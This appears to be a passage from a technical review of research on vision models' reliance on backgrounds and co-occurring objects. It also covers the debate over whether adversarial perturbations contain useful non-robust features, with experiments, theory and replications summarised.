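Accompanying objects can mislead models in the same way as scenery. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs of objects in usual combinations, such as a dog with a frisbee, and in unusual ones. Five families of models, including vision-language models, scored 5 to 11 points lower on the unusual combinations. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not consistently reduce it.

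### Vision-language models

CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds, is often used to test CLIP. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP is significantly less accurate on photographs with uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. But the two groups may differ in other ways. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap remains even after the background is replaced with grey, so reliance on backgrounds cannot explain all of it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that a fall in accuracy may reflect confusion between similar classes.

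Composites avoid this problem by keeping the animal the same. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) used 23,176 pictures of birds and kept each bird's size and position fixed. Switching between land and water changed the lead of the originally predicted class 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other also reduced accuracy in all 12 comparisons. The type of background therefore influences these models, although pasting may contribute to the effect.

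Chat models that answer questions about images can also report an absent object because the scene suggests it. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whether particular objects were present in photographs. In one example, GPT-5 made the opposite error and missed a train in an office. In a small test, four models scored 96 to 100 out of 100 on 50 questions that suited the scene and about 60 on 50 that did not. Both sets used the same images but asked about different objects, so some objects may have been harder to see. On the full set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6, and the best of the 18 models, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6.

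Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used a better control. They erased an object from a photograph but left the things that usually accompany it, as if removing a keyboard from a desk with a monitor and mouse. They then calculated

reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for an unrelated absent object

Both questions concern the same edited image, so a model's general tendency to answer "yes" largely cancels out. Across 18 models, reliance predicted which ones most often reported absent objects in unedited photographs. A model's error rate on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to how often it reported these absent objects (rank correlation −0.15), so ordinary tests can miss the problem.

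Removing the background does not always help. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA recognised 71% of objects without a background and 62% with one, but the other model, InternVL, seemed to do better with the background.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) collects questions that GPT-4o got wrong because of misleading cues, including backgrounds. The best of 15 models answered only 37.9% correctly, but low scores are likely on questions chosen because a strong model got them wrong. Fine-tuning one model on synthetic images with misleading cues raised its accuracy on new types of cue from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its performance on other questions fell by 14%, which suggests that some cues it had learned to avoid were useful elsewhere.

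### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training does not directly penalise networks for relying on a background's broad appearance, and Xiao and colleagues had already found that it did not reduce the background gap. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training can make networks rely on backgrounds more.

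They compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with ℓ2 budgets and half with ℓ∞ budgets, to networks with standard training. Two of the five benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, test which parts of an image matter by adding noise to them separately. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings.

| Benchmark | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
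|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Larger background gap in 9 of 10 networks | Larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger loss on unusual backgrounds in 10 of 10 | Larger loss in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 (10 classes) | Less sensitive to the object relative to the background | Less sensitive to the object relative to the background |
| Salient ImageNet-1M (1,000 classes) | Less sensitive to the features that define the object | No such decrease |
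| ObjectNet | Larger loss of accuracy than on ImageNet | Larger loss of accuracy than on ImageNet |

The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training but mixed for ℓ∞ training. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, 5, lost 18.9% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones, while the standard network lost 9.7%.

Lower accuracy might explain part of this. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the standard one, and Xiao and colleagues had found larger gaps in less accurate networks. But Moayeri and colleagues found that blur and noise, which affect the object and background alike, reduced accuracy in roughly the same proportion for all the networks, while the adversarially trained ones lost disproportionately more accuracy on ObjectNet. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks also had similar ImageNet accuracies at corresponding budgets, so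 low accuracy cannot easily explain why the effect was stronger for ℓ2. A standard network trained to the same low accuracy would be a more direct control.

### Why spurious features can help under attack

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model that predicts a number instead of a class. Core features determine the correct answer, and spurious features are merely correlated with them:

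Y = θ* · X + W

X contains both kinds of feature and follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The ideal weights, θ*, are zero for every spurious feature, and W is random noise. A model with weights θ predicts θ · X, and its loss is the squared error.

As in Goh's formula, the most an attacker can change the prediction is the budget times the dual norm of the weights. For a budget of ε in the ℓp norm, this is ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always choose the sign that makes the existing error worse, so the loss becomes

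( |Y − θ · X| + ε‖θ‖_q )²

Averaged over the data, this is

σ² + 2c · ε · σ · ‖θ‖_q + ε² · ‖θ‖_q²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack and c = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Adversarial training therefore penalises the size of the weights as well as the error. If spreading weight onto a spurious feature makes ‖θ‖_q smaller, the benefit can outweigh the extra error.

For an ℓ2 attacker, q is 2. Suppose one core and one spurious feature each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Weights of (1, 0) have an ℓ2 norm of 1, while weights of (0.7, 0.3) have a norm of about 0.76. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change the prediction by 0.5 with the first weights but only by about 0.38 with the second, because the budget has to cover both features.

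For an ℓ∞ attacker, q is 1, so the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, as it did for the linear classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the penalty is the same. Spreading the weight across both features doesn't protect the classifier, because the attacker can change each feature by the full budget.

The result is different if the spurious feature varies more. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 0.1 has the same effect on the prediction as 0.3 did before. The weights then add up to only 0.8, which reduces the damage an ℓ∞ attacker can do. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a budget of 0.5, the average losses are:

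| Model | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack, larger spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Core and spurious features | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern. Larger ℓ2 budgets shifted weight towards the spurious features, but larger ℓ∞ budgets did so only when those features were larger than the core ones. When they changed the correlations in the test data, models that used all the features did worse than models that used only the core ones.

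A background could count as a large feature in this sense, because turning a lawn into sea takes a much larger perturbation than erasing the fine texture of fur. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that they found no ℓ∞ effect on Salient ImageNet-1M because many of its 1,000 classes have similar backgrounds, so a smaller change can make one class's background resemble another's. This is a conjecture, since they did not measure the size of the features in photographs.

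The model also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits an object and its background better than an object and its colour. It describes the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data, not what a network learns from a limited number of images. It does not explain why some larger networks with ℓ∞ training had smaller background gaps than the standard network.

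### Spurious features are not always fragile

Some researchers have traced adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations. Moayeri and colleagues tested whether this holds generally by adding a spurious colour to CIFAR-10. They raised the red values in most images from five classes and the green values in most images from the other five, by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with standard training did better under attack as the link between colour and class grew stronger, up to four times as well as on unaltered images. Changing brightness instead of colour gave a similar result.

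The test images kept the same link between colour and class, so the tint was a reliable cue, and a small perturbation could not easily remove it. If the link were reversed, relying on the tint would cause errors. A spurious feature can therefore make a classifier more robust to small perturbations but less robust to a change of scene.

This rules out the claim that spurious features always cause adversarial vulnerability, but some may. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the imperceptible features blamed in earlier work may behave differently from the visible ones they studied. Their results are also compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, which is about non-robust features, whether or not those features are spurious.

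*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) later also found that adversarially trained networks relied more on spurious features, but it comes from the same research group. Kihara and colleagues provide some independent support. In their hue-rotation tests, an adversarially trained network was more sensitive to broad colour changes, though they did not test backgrounds.

Small perturbations may still affect the fine patterns a network uses to detect a background, such as the blades in grass. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), networks trained on adversarial perturbations of Waterbirds images focused heavily on the backgrounds. One possible reason is that the perturbations contained evidence of land or water too faint for people to notice.

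## Are perturbations made of real features? Experiments that train on them

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images to test whether perturbations consist largely of features that also help classify unaltered photographs. If so, a network should be able to learn to recognise cats from perturbations alone.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

The experiment has five steps:

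1. Train a network on ordinary photographs in the standard way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and find a small perturbation that makes the network predict it.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled images only.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, so a person looking through the new training set would see ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

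Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible content of an image has almost no connection with its label. With a fixed shift, each class takes the label of the next class in the list, so every bird is labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would then classify birds in the test set as cats and score close to 0%.

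| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11.1% |

In the shifted set, every image labelled "cat" shows a bird with a perturbation towards "cat". The network can learn nothing correct about cats from the bird, so whatever it learned about them must have come from the perturbation. The pattern in the perturbation must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats, or it would not have helped with the test images. The pattern is therefore useful and non-robust under the formal definitions. The network learned it even though the visible birds predicted the label "cat" perfectly during training.

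*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a world in which adversarial examples are only "bugs". In that world, a network gives a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the class in new photographs, perhaps because it overfitted its training set. An attacker could exploit that quantity, but a second network trained on the perturbations would learn only that quantity from them and would fail on ordinary test images.

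### Photographs rebuilt from robust features

For the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues edited the training images so that, as far as possible, only robust features still predicted the label. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded g(x), its representation of each training image x in the second-to-last layer. They then took another training image, chosen without regard to the label of x, and adjusted its pixels to minimise

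‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

The adjusted image, x_r, received the label of x. The features that the robust network uses have nearly the same values in x_r as in x. The other features of x_r come mostly from the starting image, so on average they should be unrelated to the label.

Standard training on these rebuilt images gave a network that was accurate on ordinary test images and resisted some attacks. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the images from a standard network's representation, and standard training on that set gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for rebuilding, so the images did not just encode one network's weights.

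Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks:

| Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
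| Adversarial, ordinary images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At 3/255, the rebuilt images gave about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. At the usual budget of 8/255, they gave almost none.

Engstrom and colleagues use the rebuilt images as a counterexample to any claim that gradient descent, or a particular architecture, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. The result at 3/255 supports their argument, since only the images changed and the training method stayed the same. But rebuilding the images relied on an adversarially trained network. The experiment shows that some robustness can transfer from one network to another through images, but not that such images can be made without adversarial training.

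### The link to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether shared non-robust features explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They used a ResNet-50 to make a set of perturbed images with shifted labels, then trained five architectures on it. The architectures that scored highest on ordinary test images after this training were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. The explanation predicts this pattern, but five architectures are too few to establish a precise relationship.

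Transfer has other possible explanations, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent or similar patterns of overlap between features. Transfer alone is therefore weaker evidence for useful features than the accuracy of a network trained on perturbations.

### Leaked robust features

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) questioned the result with random labels because a small perturbation can also add a little of a robust feature.

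Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation can change it by at most 0.1, so it is robust. If the labels are random, half the images with each label show cats and half show dogs, and the feature averages zero for both labels. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", so the averages become 0.1 and −0.1. A network can learn the correct rule from that difference, even though the feature is robust.

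This cannot happen with swapped labels, because the images labelled "cat" all show dogs. The attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

Goh measured the leak using ten linear features from a robust classifier, each provably robust to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.25. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the images with random labels scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a lower bound, since a more complex classifier might extract more leaked information. Goh compares this score with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The leak could therefore explain at least a quarter of the network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing.

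On the images with shifted labels, the same method scored 6.81%, which is below chance. Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection to the random labels but say they designed the shifted labels partly to rule out such leaks. Goh agrees that the shifted-label result is better supported. The lower headline figure, 43.7%, is therefore the better evidence.

### Bugs that neither transfer nor teach

Another comment in the exchange, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations without useful features of the target class. The method uses the network under attack and ten others trained for the same task from different random starting weights. The attack minimises the sum of two losses:

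loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the other ten on the original class

The perturbation must therefore fool one network while the others still classify the image correctly. Nakkiran then tested it on a newly trained network not used in the attack, and repeated the shifted-label experiment with the new perturbations. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, and the ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the ℓ2 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used.

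| Perturbations | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a new network | Accuracy after training on them, correct labels | Accuracy after training on them, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column counts an answer as right if it matches the label that the visible content had in training, for example if the network calls a bird a cat. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned almost entirely from the visible content. Such perturbations exist for nearly every image at these sizes, so a network can have many weaknesses that are not features of the data.

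However, besides avoiding features of the target class, the attack may add faint evidence for the original class, because it keeps ten networks confident in that class. The training set would pair this evidence with the wrong label, which would encourage the network to give shifted answers. Crawford and colleagues' version with random labels avoids this problem, because extra evidence for the original class would be unrelated to the label. Their network scored 11.3%, close to chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations with random labels. This supports Nakkiran's conclusion that the perturbations contain little useful information about the target class.

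Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples come from features. If some do, removing the bugs will not be enough to make a network robust. They also point out that the perturbations from which networks learned nothing useful were the ones that did not transfer, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

They add that networks trained on their shifted-label images learned the non-robust features better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's replication found the same for ℓ2 perturbations (33.2% versus 27.3%), but the reverse for ℓ∞ perturbations (23.7% versus 40.4%). Which features a network learns better evidently depends on the attack and training details.

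Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 could then fool it on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, although Engstrom and colleagues observe that wrong labels are a fault in the dataset.

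The relabelling experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. An attacker perturbs every training image towards the next class but keeps its correct label. For example, a network trained on these images learns to associate the fine patterns of deer with the label "cat", so it misclassifies ordinary deer. By Nakkiran's reasoning, perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 would make the network assign CIFAR-10 images to the preceding class 43.7% of the time.

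### Features or a copy of the first network

A network trained on perturbations might just be copying the network that made them. Eric Wallace raised this possibility in the Distill exchange. In his experiments, networks learned from images that another network had mislabelled without any attack. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a "frog", for example, the second network learns from that label to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

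Engstrom and colleagues answer that the second network must be copying features rather than weights, because the experiment works across architectures. If those features were useless on new photographs, the second network would be too.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric account of how copying could work without such features. Suppose all ordinary photographs lie on a flat surface at height 0. A network separates cats from guacamole with a boundary that stays close to this surface, dipping to −1 under the cats and rising to 1 over the guacamole. The network classifies anything above the boundary as a cat.

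The attack pushes each cat down to −2, where the network calls it guacamole, and each bowl of guacamole up to 2, where the network calls it a cat. A second network trains on the pushed images with these wrong labels. If it draws its boundary one unit from each training image, on the side facing the surface, the boundary is again at −1 under the cats and 1 over the guacamole. The second network then classifies unaltered photographs correctly, yet height is not a useful feature, because it is 0 for all of them.

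The drawing explains how labels can be recovered at the training images. It explains accuracy on new photographs only if the dips and bumps also extend to images that neither network has seen. In the model, the perturbation is also a push away from the surface on which photographs lie, whereas in the available theorems about shallow networks it is a combination of photographs.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved such a result for a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the training images x₁ to x_N are nearly at right angles to one another and that training continues indefinitely. The boundary between the two classes then depends on the sign of

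s(z) = Σ λₖ yₖ (xₖ · z)

where z is the image to classify, yₖ is 1 or −1 according to the class of image k, and the weights λₖ are positive. To push an image towards class t, also 1 or −1, the attack adds

δ = ε · t · v / ‖v‖, where v = Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ

Every perturbation towards the positive class is therefore a blend of all the training images, with the positive ones added and the negative ones subtracted. It contains information about both classes, even though it may look like noise.

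The boundary of a network trained on the relabelled images depends on the sign of two terms added together:

(Σ μₙ tₙ (xₙ · z)) / Σ μₙ + ε · s(z) / ‖v‖

The weights μₙ are positive. The first term comes from the visible images and the second from the perturbations, and the second always has the same sign as the original network's answer. With random labels, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image that is weakly correlated with all the training images, the first term is at most proportional to 1/N, while the second is proportional to 1/√N. With enough images, the perturbations therefore determine the answer, and the new network gives the same answer as the original. The exceptions are mainly test images that closely resemble a few training images.

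The theory requires perturbations to shrink as the training set grows, but those in real attacks do not. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed this condition and the requirement that images be nearly at right angles to each other. It showed that each perturbation is still close to a weighted sum of training images, with more weight on images similar to the one under attack. The two networks agree on a test image if it is far enough from both boundaries and the weighted sums that govern their answers have the same sign. However, the number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs, and training must barely change each unit. The theorem also covers only combinations of raw images, whereas deep networks can detect more complex features.

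These theorems describe how a second network copies the first, whether or not the first has learned anything general. In one simulation, Kumano and colleagues trained the first network on random noise with random labels, which it memorised. They then trained a second network on fresh noise plus perturbations from the first, and it assigned the original images their labels with up to 99% accuracy. Learning from perturbations is therefore not enough to show that they contain useful features. The second network's correct classification of new photographs in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the important evidence for that.

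Kumano and colleagues also repeated that experiment with other kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, random labels gave 77.1% accuracy with ℓ2 perturbations and 77.2% with ℓ∞ perturbations. Shifted labels gave 42.8% and 51.5%, respectively. Even perturbations that changed only a few pixels gave 54.9% with random labels. But when the researchers added perturbations to noise instead of photographs, accuracy was about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and 28% to 33% on MNIST. They suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for the network to learn anything that applies to them. Another possibility is that perturbations work only in combination with the rest of an image, as Zhang and colleagues found for the fine detail that misleads networks on unaltered photographs.

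### Other ways of learning

So far, every network had learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without them. They compared labelled training with three alternatives:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image.
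- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

The researchers made two versions of CIFAR-10, rebuilding its images from a robust network's representation for one and from a standard network's for the other. They used each method to train a network on each version, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representation. To compare the methods, they divided each test accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

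The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust features. At a ratio of 0.307, a method that reached 90% with ordinary images would score about 28%, still above the 10% expected by guessing. With labelled training alone, the original datasets of Ilyas and colleagues gave almost equal ratios of 0.854 and 0.823.

Similarly, adversarial perturbations transferred well between three architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a method of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images to indicate a class.

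The comparison with backdoors is overstated, because a planted pattern helps only with images that contain it, while the non-robust features helped to classify unaltered test photographs. A method can also fail to learn a feature that predicts the label. For instance, training a network to fill in missing parts of a picture does little to make it represent a pattern that changes each pixel by only a few levels, and the linear classifier cannot use a pattern that the representation leaves out.

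The results weaken the claim that the data alone explain transfer. All four methods started from the same photographs but seem to have learned different fragile features. The data therefore limit which features a network can learn, and the training method influences which of those it does learn. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for this in 2019, when they denied that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset.

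Li and colleagues also tested the networks trained on images rebuilt from robust features. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, robust accuracy after labelled training was 12.37% in one set of experiments and 3.52% in another. It was 2.73% after masked image modelling and 0.23% after contrastive learning. The results depended heavily on data augmentation, so the exact figures may not carry over to other training procedures. But they are consistent with the replication by Crawford and colleagues, in which training on rebuilt images gave much less robustness than adversarial training.

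### From bugs to shared features

Nakkiran's perturbations and those of an ordinary attack are extreme cases, and a given adversarial example could fall anywhere between them. Crawford and colleagues devised a measure to place it. They train four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, but from different random starting weights, and average the class probabilities that they give. The measure is

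JS_Δ = JS(average prediction for the original, average prediction for the altered image) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means the four other networks also classify the altered image as belonging to a different class. A value near 0 means the perturbation works only on the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug.

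They checked that low values go with fragile weaknesses by randomly cropping the altered images, rotating them slightly and changing their colours. Ordinary PGD examples at a budget of 16/255 kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

The next table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a JS_Δ below 0.10. The second column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly.

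| Attack budget | Standard training | SAM | Standard training on rebuilt robust images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, most successful attacks at the smallest budget exploited bugs, while nearly all at 8/255 also affected the other networks. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's method found one for almost every image. But PGD keeps raising the target class's probability after the network's answer has changed, so with a larger budget it goes on to alter features that other networks share.

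SAM reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest ℓ∞ change that altered the shared features averaged 0.013 (about three pixel levels) with both standard training and SAM, compared with 0.051 (about 13 levels) with adversarial training. A training method can therefore remove many bugs without making the features more robust.

Crawford and colleagues used the measure to investigate why robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 2.0% after standard training on the rebuilt images, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. If the rebuilt images protected against non-robust features but not against bugs, most successful attacks should have been bugs, but only 9.6% had a JS_Δ below 0.10. They conclude that non-robust features had returned. As further evidence, they rebuilt the images again using the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The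 new images looked like their starting pictures, as they do when a standard network guides the process.

Their explanation is that robust features are made up of many useful non-robust ones. A robust network might combine thousands of faint details into a stable measure of "dog", but a network given standard training on the same images can use those details separately. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that some fragile features are small parts of meaningful patterns. It also means that it may be impossible to remove all the non-robust features from a dataset while keeping the robust ones.

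However, the measure cannot prove that a shared weakness comes from the data, because all five networks have the same architecture and training method, which could also cause it. A high value is therefore only moderate evidence of a useful feature, while a low value is good evidence of a bug specific to one network. Repeating the test with networks trained by different methods would help separate the two explanations for a shared weakness.

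### Medical images

Non-robust features occur in medical images as well as in photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images, including X-rays, tissue slides and ultrasound scans. They used random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some classes have far more images than others.

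Networks trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five collections. They scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%. Because the targets were random, leaked robust features may account for some of these results.

The researchers also compared standard and adversarial training, both on ordinary test images and on copies with corruptions such as blur, noise and changes of contrast:

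| Images | Standard, ordinary test | Adversarial, ordinary test | Standard, corrupted test | Adversarial, corrupted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points for most collections, though the pneumonia X-rays were an exception. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74%, and the others scored almost zero.

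Relying on fragile features may therefore be reasonable for a hospital that always uses the same scanner and settings, but risky for one whose images vary. However, the corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not train their models on them. Adding blurred and noisy images to standard training might close part of the gap with fewer drawbacks than adversarial training.

### How much of the features thesis stands

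The central claim, that standard attacks change patterns that help to classify new photographs, has held up. The best evidence is the experiment with shifted labels, because neither leaked robust features nor memorised labels can explain its result. Three other groups have repeated it on CIFAR-10, with figures from 23.7% to 51.5% for ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The effect is therefore reliable, but its size depends heavily on the attack and the training.

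Comparisons on unaltered photographs also suggest that fragile detail is useful on balance. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard network with adversarially trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet. With an ℓ2 training budget of 0.5, there were 3,803 images that only the standard network got right and 2,317 that only the adversarially trained one did. With a budget of 3, the figures were 8,463 and 1,807. The standard network's advantage was larger when the other network had learned to ignore more fragile detail, although adversarial training may also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

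The title of the original paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is too strong. Nearly every image has some adversarial examples that use real features and others that do not, and an attacker can choose between them. The success of the rebuilt images also does not show that data are the whole cause, since the robustness they produced originally came from adversarial training and mostly disappeared at the usual perturbation size.

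The experiments also don't show what the features are. A network that learns about cats from a perturbation might be using the grain of their fur, the sofas they often sit on or an artefact of the camera. Any of these could predict "cat" in new photographs from the same collection, so test accuracy on that collection doesn't show which one the network uses.

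## Is the brittleness an artefact of training?

Even if photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, a network need not rely on them. The case for blaming the training procedure has three premises:

1. A network could do the same task both accurately and robustly.
2. Standard training does not find such a network.
3. A different way of training does.

If all three are true, a better procedure should remove the brittleness without any new photographs.

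The second premise has the most support. The implicit-bias theorems prove it for certain small networks, and tests of large ones support it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports attacks on transformers and convolutional networks that had not been trained on perturbed images. At a very small ℓ∞ budget, robust accuracy ranged from 48.1% for one transformer to 6.1% for ShuffleNet, a small convolutional network. These differences disappeared when the budget was raised slightly to 0.01, about two and a half pixel levels, where all the models had a robust accuracy of roughly zero.

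### A curriculum modelled on infant vision

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether networks benefit from a similar start. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training images in three ways:

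- Blur starts strong and fades as the simulated age rises.
- A contrast filter splits each image into waves, as in the Fourier experiments, and deletes those weaker than a threshold. The threshold falls with age.
- Colour starts as grey and gradually becomes full colour. At 25% colour, for example, the dull red (200, 50, 50) becomes (121, 84, 84).

The networks, mostly ResNet-50s, were tested only on ordinary sharp images. On ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, shape bias rose from 0.34 with standard training to 0.90 with the slowest version of the curriculum, close to the human figure of about 0.96. A version that moved through development four times as fast reached 0.70 and was also slightly more accurate than standard training, at 65.0% against 63.0%.

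The contrast filter had the largest effect, raising shape bias to 0.73 on its own, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture.

The order of the images also mattered. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network was trained on images with the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order. This control is valuable because it changes the training procedure but not the mix of images.

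A high shape bias can be misleading, so Lu and colleagues also tested on IllusionBench, a set of scenes arranged to form the outline of an object, such as a cat made of clouds. The model trained on ImageNet with the slowest curriculum recognised 36.2% of the hidden shapes, compared with 8.7% for standard training and 14.3% for training on stylised images.

The evidence on adversarial perturbations is much weaker. The largest budget tested was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 1/31 of the usual 8/255. This is a quarter of one pixel level, so rounding to whole levels would erase the perturbation in an ordinary image file. Even at this budget, the curriculum network misclassified most of the images, although the curriculum raised accuracy from 11% to 39% under PGD and from 17% to 40% under the fast gradient sign method.

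The attacks had direct access to the network. Because the curriculum alters only training images, no filter at test time could hide the gradients. This removes one common reason to adapt an attack to a defence. However, Lu and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't need gradients. Their "black-box attacks" were random noise, which does not search for a network's weaknesses. They also report the shuffled-order control only for shape bias, so the gain under attack may come from the altered images rather than their order.

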